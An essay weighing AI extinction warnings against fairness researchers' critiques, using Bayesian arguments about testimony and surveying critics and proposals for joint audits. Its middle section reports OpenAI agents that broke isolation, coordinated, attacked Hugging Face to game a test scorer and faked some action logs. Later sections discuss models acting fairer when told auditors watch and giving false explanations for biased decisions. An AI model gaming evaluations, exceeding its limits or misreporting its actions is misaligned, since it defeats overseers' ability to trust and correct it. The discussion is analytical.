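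If the omission claim is true, it is therefore a good reason to distrust how such people divide money and attention among dangers. It doesn't show that the correct order is the reverse of theirs. Better information might raise the 20 only to 60, and finding out requires evidence like that in audits and court records.

### What a discredited witness leaves behind

Many people treat the worry of those who know about AI as a kind of testimony. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what happens if privilege discredits the people who worry.

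Suppose 1,000 new technologies look about as risky as AI does before we consider this group's opinion, and 50 of them (5 percent) are seriously dangerous. The group worries about 80 percent of the dangerous technologies, or 40, and 40 percent of the harmless ones, or 380. Learning that the group worries about a particular technology therefore raises the chance that it is dangerous from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent (40 out of 420).

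Now suppose the critics are right and the group worries because of who its members are. It worries about 80 percent of the technologies whether or not they are dangerous, which makes 40 dangerous ones and 760 harmless ones. The chance that a technology it worries about is dangerous is 40 out of 800, which is the 5 percent we started with.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simplest in odds, where 5 percent is 1 to 19:

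$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of worry if the danger is serious}}{\text{chance of worry if it is not}}$$

When the fraction is 2, the odds become 2 to 19, or 9.5 percent. When it is 1, the odds stay the same. Discrediting the group removes the support its worry gave, but adds no evidence that the danger is unreal. The worry would be evidence against the danger only if the fraction were below 1, meaning that the group was *less* likely to worry when the danger is serious. Few critics hold the extreme version of the "criti-hype" theory that comes close to implying this, in which a company with a truly deadly product keeps quiet and only a company with a harmless one advertises it as deadly. If the group worried about 40 percent of the dangerous technologies and 80 percent of the harmless ones, its worry would lower the probability to 2.6 percent.

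The starting figure needs independent support. Someone who took the 5 percent from worried researchers can't discard their testimony and keep the number. They have to work out what figure the arguments support without that testimony.

The calculation also shows when a group's make-up matters. If a second group also worries, and is just as reliable and reaches its opinion independently, the figure rises from 9.5 to 17.4 percent, but it stays at 9.5 percent if the second group merely repeats the first. People who went to the same universities and read the same websites may well share the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who reached their opinions independently. This is a sound reason to care about uniformity, though shared reading is probably a better sign of it than race or gender.

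### The same test for the unworried

Fairness researchers mostly dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI, and their grants and reputations depend on work on present harms. If they would dismiss the danger whether or not it was serious, their dismissal shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Their findings on biased systems deserve much more weight, because other people can repeat an audit without trusting the auditor.

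Sceptics inside the industry have interests too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which has reasons to want calm customers and lenient regulators. If readers dismissed arguments on grounds of financial interest, they could ignore *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, and would miss one of the better cases against the worry.

Richards and colleagues ask what would have to happen for a rogue AI to kill everyone. They write that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting them or altering their environment. AI does not currently compete with anyone for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably want to keep its suppliers alive. It might stop needing people only if mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping all ran without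 them. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. Autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction is another route, but governments would have to build those weapons first.

Whether a chip factory needs workers does not depend on who pays Agüera y Arcas. The argument is weaker where it assumes that people will recognise a checkpoint and act on it, because companies and governments often have strong reasons to keep automating.

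The philosopher Carissa Véliz applies the test to everyone. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as writing that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". A group of nine forecasters had put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. In another study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. The different questions and dates explain only part of that gap. If Véliz is right, forecasts hardly depend on the size of the danger, and reassuring ones deserve no more trust than frightening ones. She nevertheless thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth.

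Véliz also argues that technology executives may believe their fortunes and bunkers protect them better than they do, while the people who carry most of the risk make none of the decisions. She compares the executives to the bankers of 2008. On this account, wealth leads people to underestimate the danger rather than exaggerate it, as the white male effect would suggest.

### Philip Ball on the source of the warnings

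The most developed recent argument against trusting company staff is *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), by the British science writer Philip Ball. He complains that journalists gave huge coverage to Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger but hardly examined the "provenance" of what they said. He says people assumed that those who build the technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of "super-smart men (it's always men)" whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now believes it. On that view, if AI is the product of special genius, it must also be specially dangerous.

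The argument about background differs from the usual argument about money. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that talk of doom serves the industry's need for investment. He also discloses that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors, so a strict rule against trusting people with a financial interest would count against him too. But money gives AI company staff reasons both to speak and to keep quiet. Alarm may impress investors, yet it also encourages politicians to ban the product, and Coxon resigned before he gave his warning. It is hard to tell from financial interest alone what these people would say if there were no danger.

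In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that Coxon was truly worried and that Hubinger acted in good faith. He complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at a figure of more than 10 percent, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". That complaint is fair, and it would be equally fair whatever Hubinger's sex or wealth.

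In the terms of the calculation, Ball is claiming that people who have absorbed the myth will worry whether or not there is any danger. Recruitment makes this more plausible. Researchers who feared advanced AI founded Anthropic, and others joined because they shared the fear, so one would expect worried people there whatever the evidence. But a fear people brought with them doesn't explain why they later change their minds. Dario Amodei, for example, says the behaviour of newer models changed his mind about a slowdown.

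Staff also see systems that the public can't. This makes them better sources on what current models do, but it gives them no special knowledge of how humanity might end. Ball similarly points out that Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize does not make him an authority on consciousness.

Ball's argument is a good reason to give company warnings less weight than newspapers did in September. It can't support the title of his October article, because doubts about the source of the claim that AI will kill us are not evidence that it won't. Ball says the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the subject, not probabilities, but a legislator deciding whether to vote for a ban still needs some idea of the probability.

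### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball was unimpressed and wrote that he could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. That is an advantage, because anyone can examine the attack and its value as evidence doesn't depend on Coxon.

Two researchers from METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated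 from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack.

An expert quoted by Scientific American in July said that the system had done what it was asked to do, by cheating, and had "not gone rogue". The magazine reported that the system broke into Hugging Face to get the test's hidden answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Even so, of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

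The investigators work for organisations concerned with loss of control, which may have led them to exaggerate the attack. OpenAI may have wanted to play it down, and it could redact text and gave them comments on tone. Ball writes that OpenAI commissioned the report, but Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment. The basic story doesn't depend on trusting either party, because Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

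Critics blame OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack. She also argues that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, as an example of playing the incident down. Buckley said that the AI didn't want to hack anything, and that people had built a test that measured success by whether the system achieved an objective.

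Buckley meant this to be reassuring, but it is very close to the alignment problem. Negligence explains how the agents got out better than it explains why so many joined an attack they had identified as out of bounds. Negligence is also part of the danger, since people who fear losing control of AI don't assume that every company will be careful. Anthropic's models have also acted outside their limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses three incidents across the two companies in which no one had specifically authorised what the systems did.

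All this supports the second step of the argument for existential risk, that a system's goals may differ from those people intended. It gives much weaker support to the third step, that people may be unable to correct such a system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. According to Mitchell, their operators could have switched them off at any time "had they been paying attention". That is a large condition, but failing to watch a system is very different from being unable to stop it. The agents faked some records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, but the fakes were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer, not human investigators.

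80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concedes that the incidents did no significant damage, but warns that this may not last. The concession carries some weight because this careers organisation has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and would have had good reason to mention serious damage. Nathan Robinson has asked how an AI would go on to kill everyone, and the attack does not show how.

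How far the attack should move the 5 percent depends on how likely it would have been if superintelligence posed no serious danger. Someone who agrees with Khlaaf may think careless testing would have produced it anyway, and stay at 5. Someone who thinks such an attack is twice as likely if the danger is serious should move to 9.5, the same figure that a moderately reliable group of worriers would have justified. But the two can now argue about transcripts. Once they have read them, Coxon's opinion that agents break rules adds nothing, and neither do his salary, his race or his sex. The transcripts don't establish whether agents that cheat on a test would go on to kill eight billion people. On that question the public still depends on other people's judgement, so it still has reason to ask where that judgement comes from.

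## How fairness researchers respond

Fairness researchers disagree about how much to fear superintelligence. Some reject the warnings as a distraction that serves AI companies. Others want governments to deal first with present harms and concentrated power, regardless of who is giving the warnings. Some want the word "safety" to cover discrimination, and some want fairness and safety researchers to work together. One person can hold several of these views.

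### Rejecting the warnings

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the open letter of March 2023 within days. They had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper that led to Gebru's dismissal from Google. The paper described a language model as a program that uses statistical patterns to string words together without understanding them, and warned that such models absorb the prejudices in their training text.

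In their reply, they supported some of the letter's requests, such as labelling machine-made media, but called its talk of powerful digital minds fearmongering. They said the letter ignored three harms: companies exploit workers and take people's data, synthetic media spread prejudice and pollute public information, and a few people are gaining too much power. They asked for laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. The letter had also said that society needs time to adapt to AI, and they answered that people should not have to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals". They overstated what the letter ignored, because it had warned about machine-made propaganda, which is close to the second harm.

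Gebru has since emphasized privilege and money more. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that billionaires think about bunkers and killer machines because they are "so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them". She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he did not worry about climate change instead. He said climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She thinks the executives are really saying that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

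The remark about bunkers applies the insulation claim to billionaires, so it can't explain why ordinary Americans tell pollsters they are worried. She also says OpenAI and Anthropic talked up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, and that they now use the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. If both selling and not selling count as support for her theory about their financial motives, the share sales are no evidence for it.

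Gebru's political argument is stronger. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that courts don't hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. An industry can capture its regulator whether or not its product is dangerous, so proof that superintelligence is a real threat would not refute this charge. According to Fakti.bg, Gebru also told CNN that treating AI mainly as a national security issue removes decisions about it from public debate and draws attention away from discrimination.

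Gebru also has a programme of her own. In an interview with Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, she said that critics spend their careers telling companies what not to do, and so live in "someone else's imagination". Her grandmother could not read and spoke only Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Gebru asks what an internet built for her grandmother would look like, whereas the industry would have told her to learn to read first. During the war in Tigray, which Gebru calls a genocide, she reported hateful posts in Tigrinya and was told, in effect, that its speakers brought in too little advertising revenue to justify the effort. In her view, the technology industry has already contributed to mass killing by neglecting people it considered unprofitable. That history explains better than her remarks about billionaires why she resents being asked to put a hypothetical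 catastrophe first.

Ball reports Bender's recent complaint that journalists treat industry insiders as experts, whether they promise paradise or predict doom, and put critics in a "sceptics box". This complaint would be fair even if the insiders were right.

### Answers to the distraction argument

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has warned about existential risk for years, responded to the charge that such work distracts from bias in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022). She described alignment as the problem of bias on a far larger scale, because both involve handing decisions to systems that people don't fully understand and can't always audit. Research into how a model works internally can show when it is misleading people and when it is discriminating, so some of the money that critics see as diverted from bias may be paying for tools that fairness researchers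 can use. This argument applies to only part of the spending, because work on, say, keeping an agent from copying itself does little for a rejected job applicant.

A harder objection for Gebru and Bender is that the systems have changed since 2021. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru thinks that OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress laypeople and spread a false story about superintelligence, and that politicians rely on press releases when they should consult mathematicians. Mathematicians can now check some of these claims. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can verify, though the company said the others might contain errors. "Faulty" and "unreliable" are poor descriptions of a program that can produce new proofs, although proving theorems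 is still a long way from outwitting humanity.

Gebru could reply that a system can prove theorems and still be unreliable. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example, since the agents were skilled enough to break in and unreliable enough to ignore their limits. But people who fear losing control of AI are worried about just this combination, so the systems' unreliability is not evidence against the danger.

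Not all scholars who are suspicious of the technology industry reject the warnings. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan studies technology and global development, has taught in Ghana, and wrote a book against what its subtitle calls the "cult of technology". In WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), he rates disasters by the number of zeros in the number of people affected. He guesses that AI could already cause a level four or five disaster, harming tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and that level nine, meaning billions, could be years or even months away. His examples are attacks on power grids, water supplies and air traffic control. If a city loses power for a week, he says, patients who depend on medical devices die and sanitation collapses. He takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but is sceptical that AI could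 easily kill everyone.

Gebru's preferred remedy is liability under existing law, which already has some force against biased systems. Derek Mobley's case against Workday, for example, rests on ordinary anti-discrimination statutes. But a lawsuit begins after the damage, and it requires a surviving plaintiff and a defendant who can pay. Gebru might answer that small accidents usually come before large ones, and that companies would watch their agents more closely if they had to pay for every break-in the agents committed. This answer works if AI systems fail early and visibly, but it works badly if a capable system behaves well until nobody can stop it, as proponents of the existential-risk argument predict.

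### Urgent harms and concentrated power

On the day that the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI teacher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accept that progress in AI has perhaps made extinction more probable. They deny that preventing it is a global priority, for these reasons:

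- A global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Most signatories, they think, believe that runaway AI still requires a scientific advance that nobody can predict.
- Anything a rogue machine might do, a malicious or careless person with a machine's help will probably be able to do sooner.
- Existing systems already do concentrated harm and will increase inequality, and people can start to reduce these harms now.
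- Throughout history the greatest risks of technology have come from people who used it to gain wealth and power. The executives who signed are well placed to do that, and the rules they propose would strengthen their position.

None of these reasons depends on the signatories' race or sex, or on whether they have suffered discrimination. Lazar and colleagues want groups missing from the list of signatories to have more influence, but their case for urgency would be the same if the list had been representative.

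The main difficulty is that a distant danger can require immediate work. Suppose a town's school has a leaking roof, and engineers expect a great flood in twelve years. If a flood wall takes ten years to build, the town must start it within two years. Although the roof seems more urgent, repairing it first is sensible only if that leaves enough money for the wall. With superintelligence, nobody knows how far off the danger is or how long preparation would take, so "urgent" can't simply mean "already happening".

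Lazar and colleagues offer a partial answer by recommending institutions that reduce today's risks and can also respond to new ones. They ask why anyone would trust a society to control future systems if it won't control the present ones. An agency that learned to inspect hiring software would have inspectors, legal powers and experience when something more dangerous arrived. But that experience might be the wrong kind, since an inspector who compares selection rates has not learned how to contain an AI agent that attacks other companies' computers.

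Their premise about timing is also out of date, since Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger talk about the next ten years. Lazar and colleagues wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. By that reasoning, someone who now expects disaster within a few years should ask for something at least as drastic as the bill by Sanders and Casar. Lazar and colleagues also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such systems at all. Two years later, the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence made public support one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

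Lazar returned to the subject in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a *Science* editorial written with Alondra Nelson, who had led work on an "AI Bill of Rights" in the Biden White House. They argued that technical research alone can't make AI safe, and that no group of experts should decide by itself which risks count or whose values a system should follow. The second point matters because a system that perfectly obeyed a police state would solve the alignment problem for its owner but leave everyone else worse off.

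Members of this group have since said more about superintelligence itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise around new technology. They expect people to control it by familiar means, including audits, monitoring and limits on what a program may access. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. Howard had made a similar case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

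The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for both sides of that argument. Familiar controls would probably have prevented it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but one of the world's most experienced AI companies had failed to apply them. Narayanan and Nelson have kept talking to the people who are worried. Both are among the many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, though this does not mean that they share his fear. The report covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

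Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded Adaption, raises the concern about power and also flatly denies the danger. She told NDTV, in *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, that executives who call for a slowdown are claiming the right to set everybody's pace, and that nobody can say everything must stop except their own work. She added that OpenAI once thought its early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, a warning that now looks quaint. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but we can infer little about a strong model from a premature alarm about a weak one. She also calls a slowdown "largely a cosmetic statement" because capable models are already in use. A pause would not recall those models, but it could delay the more capable ones that Coxon fears.

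### Making "safety" include discrimination

Silva and Oduro reject the division that assigns catastrophe to safety research and racism to ethics. Mírian Silva did most of her work on their study as a fellow of Black in AI Safety & Ethics (BASE), which supported the research. The fellowship's name includes both fields, and its support for the study is a small exception to the pattern the study found.

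These researchers mainly demand a system for evaluating and regulating AI that is accountable to Black communities. They don't offer a finished design and say they still need to work out what a good assessment would contain. Their criticism of the companies' frameworks suggests that safeguards should start when a model performs differently across racial groups, reinforces stereotypes at scale, or systematically disadvantages Black users in areas such as housing, employment or criminal justice. They also warn that a paper can name anti-Blackness without doing anything to improve Black people's lives, so they would not be satisfied if more safety papers merely mentioned race.

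To apply the first of these conditions, a company has to choose which difference between groups will stop a release. Fairness measures can conflict, as they did in ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe over COMPAS. The need to choose is a practical argument for Silva and Oduro's demand. Engineers can calculate the error rates, but the people who would bear the errors have a better claim to say which errors are worse. Those people may disagree, and someone would then have to decide who speaks for them.

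In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) gives a technical reason for widening the term. Software can reject an applicant for reasons tied to her race or sex without having crashed or been hacked. He classifies this harm as misalignment because the system has failed to learn a value the public broadly shares. On this view, a biased hiring tool is an existing example of the alignment problem.

But Deepak P. doubts that the label "safety" will help. He argues that governments and companies mostly use the word to mean avoiding visible accidents, whereas discrimination is often invisible to the person it harms. A company could certify racist police software as "safe AI" because it works as intended and resists hackers. He therefore wants openness about a system's code and training data, the objectives its makers gave it, and the reasons for each decision.

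He also claims that talk of AI safety had already pushed the European Union's AI Act away from protecting people. His evidence is a change of wording between the 2021 draft and a December 2023 press release, which is not enough to support the claim. The same press release included a promise to respect fundamental rights, and the final law requires some users of high-risk systems to assess their effects on those rights, which the original draft did not.

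Silva and Oduro share his fear of a misleading label. They warn that readers may take their findings as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". For example, a safety team could add one automated bias score to a list of 50 and drop the interviews and field studies that reveal most about how people are harmed. They therefore demand accountability along with inclusion, so that communities could reject a test that measured the wrong thing.

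Safety researchers also had a tactical reason to keep their distance from bias after the British government told its AI institute to leave the subject alone and American officials attacked diversity programmes. Silva and Oduro admit that abandoning work on bias is tempting in these conditions, but urge researchers to resist. Resisting could protect work on racism or only endanger work on catastrophe. The outcome depends on the government, and neither side has much evidence about it.

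### Proposals for joint work

Proposals to join the two fields are older than the open letters. One is *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave, the philosopher who suggested that fear of AI comes from an old belief in rule by the cleverest, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risk. They called the division into two camps a mistake because the two sets of concerns are closely connected. Cave evidently saw no conflict between criticising the origins of the fear and working with people who have it.

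Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024) distinguishes two forms of existential risk. In the usual account, which she calls *decisive*, a superintelligence causes one sudden catastrophe. In the *accumulative* account, smaller harms weaken a society until an ordinary shock brings it down. For example, unfair welfare software might destroy trust in the state, and fake videos might discredit the press. If hackers then shut off the power, few people would believe official instructions, and order could collapse. If such a sequence is possible, work on discrimination also reduces existential risk. The theory's weakness is that almost any harm can be presented as a step towards collapse. Using it to set priorities requires knowing which harms reinforce one another and how strongly.

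Roytburg and Miller, who found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with their own kind, describe two complaints that keep them apart. Ethics researchers say that safety research is a distraction. Safety researchers say that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. To overcome this, Roytburg and Miller propose three measures:

1. *Shared benchmarks.* A model would have to resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and also treat groups fairly.
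2. *Shared venues.* Conferences would run joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. The organisers would need to change their habits, since even the conference where Roytburg and Miller published tends to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks.
3. *Shared methods.* Fairness auditors would borrow tools for examining a model's internals. Safety researchers would borrow participatory design, in which the people affected help to shape a system, to find out which "human values" a model should follow.

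A model should have to pass each part of the benchmark separately. If the benchmark averaged the two results, a model could make up for discrimination with an excellent defence against tricks.

Roytburg and Miller underestimate the political obstacle to joint work. They cite broad support for the 2023 moratorium and the founding of two laboratories, Gebru's institute and Safe Superintelligence, as evidence of common ground. But Gebru and Bender publicly attacked the moratorium letter, and Safe Superintelligence is a company that intends to build the superintelligence Gebru considers a fantasy. A new conference track won't persuade people to join a field they think lends respectability to a marketing campaign. Joint work is more likely between researchers who disagree about extinction but need the same evidence.

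### One audit for discrimination and deception

A hypothetical outside audit of a hiring agent illustrates what they could share. Suppose an employer wants a language model to read applications for clerical jobs. The auditors write 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one name is distinctively white and the other distinctively Black, and test them under four conditions. The numbers below are invented.

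| Condition | White names passed | Black names passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious test, with bare CVs | 300 | 294 | 0.98 |
| Hidden among real applications | 300 | 225 | 0.75 |
| Hidden, with a reminder to treat everyone equally | 300 | 228 | 0.76 |
| Hidden, with a notice that auditors will check the decisions | 300 | 288 | 0.96 |

A fairness auditor who ran only the obvious test would pass the model, but its ratio among real applications fails the four-fifths rule. The realistic details might explain that drop, so the second row alone doesn't show that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In the last two rows, a reminder about equality changes almost nothing, but a notice about auditors removes most of the gap, which suggests that the model responds to being watched. Safety researchers look for the same behaviour when they worry that a system will hide a dangerous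 tendency until its developers stop testing it.

The auditors then read the model's explanations. Suppose that in the second condition there were 75 pairs in which only the applicant with the white name passed, and none the other way round. In 60 of these, the explanation attributes the Black applicant's rejection to a gap in employment. The applicant who passed had exactly the same gap, so it can't account for the difference. The paired test for discrimination therefore also detects false explanations, though it can't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. The auditors should also submit some applications twice, because a model that often makes different decisions on the same application would split some pairs by chance.

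*Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks, reports hiring experiments in which models showed bias that did not appear in their written reasoning. Instructions not to discriminate did not work reliably. Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender and removed them as the models ran, which reduced the bias to less than 2.5 percentage points. A technique from safety research had reduced a bias of the kind fairness researchers study, and the experiments also gave safety researchers a natural example of a model whose stated reasons were false.

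Both kinds of auditor therefore need more access than typing questions into a chatbot gives them. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internals and the records of how its developers built it. They presented the paper at FAccT, the main fairness conference, although Casper works on safety.

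The two audits overlap only partly. A fairness auditor would also need selection rates for real applicants, which paired tests can't supply. A deception auditor would want to give the model a long task and a chance to tamper with its own logs, which has nothing to do with hiring. Deepak P.'s warning also applies, because a company could pass only the easier half and still advertise a single "safe" seal. Publishing the two results separately would make that harder.

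### The split on the left

The same disagreement divided the political left in the autumn of 2026. Phillips describes activists who were already organising against data centres, surveillance, data theft and bad working conditions in poor countries, and saw the extinction warnings as a threat to that work. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a decade-old public relations game. Phillips responds with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf is real and false alarms are dangerous because people stop listening before it comes. He also argues that people who find extinction implausible can still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics admit, a position close to Toyama's.

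Phillips concedes that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the millennium bug, did not come true. But the millennium bug is a poor example of a false alarm, because programmers spent years fixing computers before the date arrived, and a disaster that people prevented looks afterwards much like one that was never going to happen.

Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, accepts that AI systems may soon escape human control, but the programme presents the capitalists behind them as the greater risk. The historian Jill Lepore tells him that companies should not run this technology without public oversight. People who share this view have reason to support a ban on superintelligence even if they doubt that it could kill everyone, because a ban would stop Sam Altman and Elon Musk from deciding whether to build it.

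Gebru objects to how Sanders and Casar came to write their bill. According to MDZ, she thinks the time between a company's technical announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps shrinking, and that such haste produces badly written laws. The bill's history gives her view some support, because its sponsors had to narrow their definition of superintelligence within three weeks.

The bill is harder to explain if the warnings serve the industry. It threatens prison sentences, and both OpenAI and Anthropic want something much weaker than its permanent ceiling. If the warnings were marketing, a ban on the product would mean they had failed. Critics can reply that the ban is unlikely to pass, and that the fear behind it will instead produce a milder law that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The final text of any law will help test that prediction. Costly licences combined with protection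 from lawsuits would suggest regulatory capture, but a law that left people like Mobley free to sue and gave outside auditors access to the models would be hard to explain as the industry's work.
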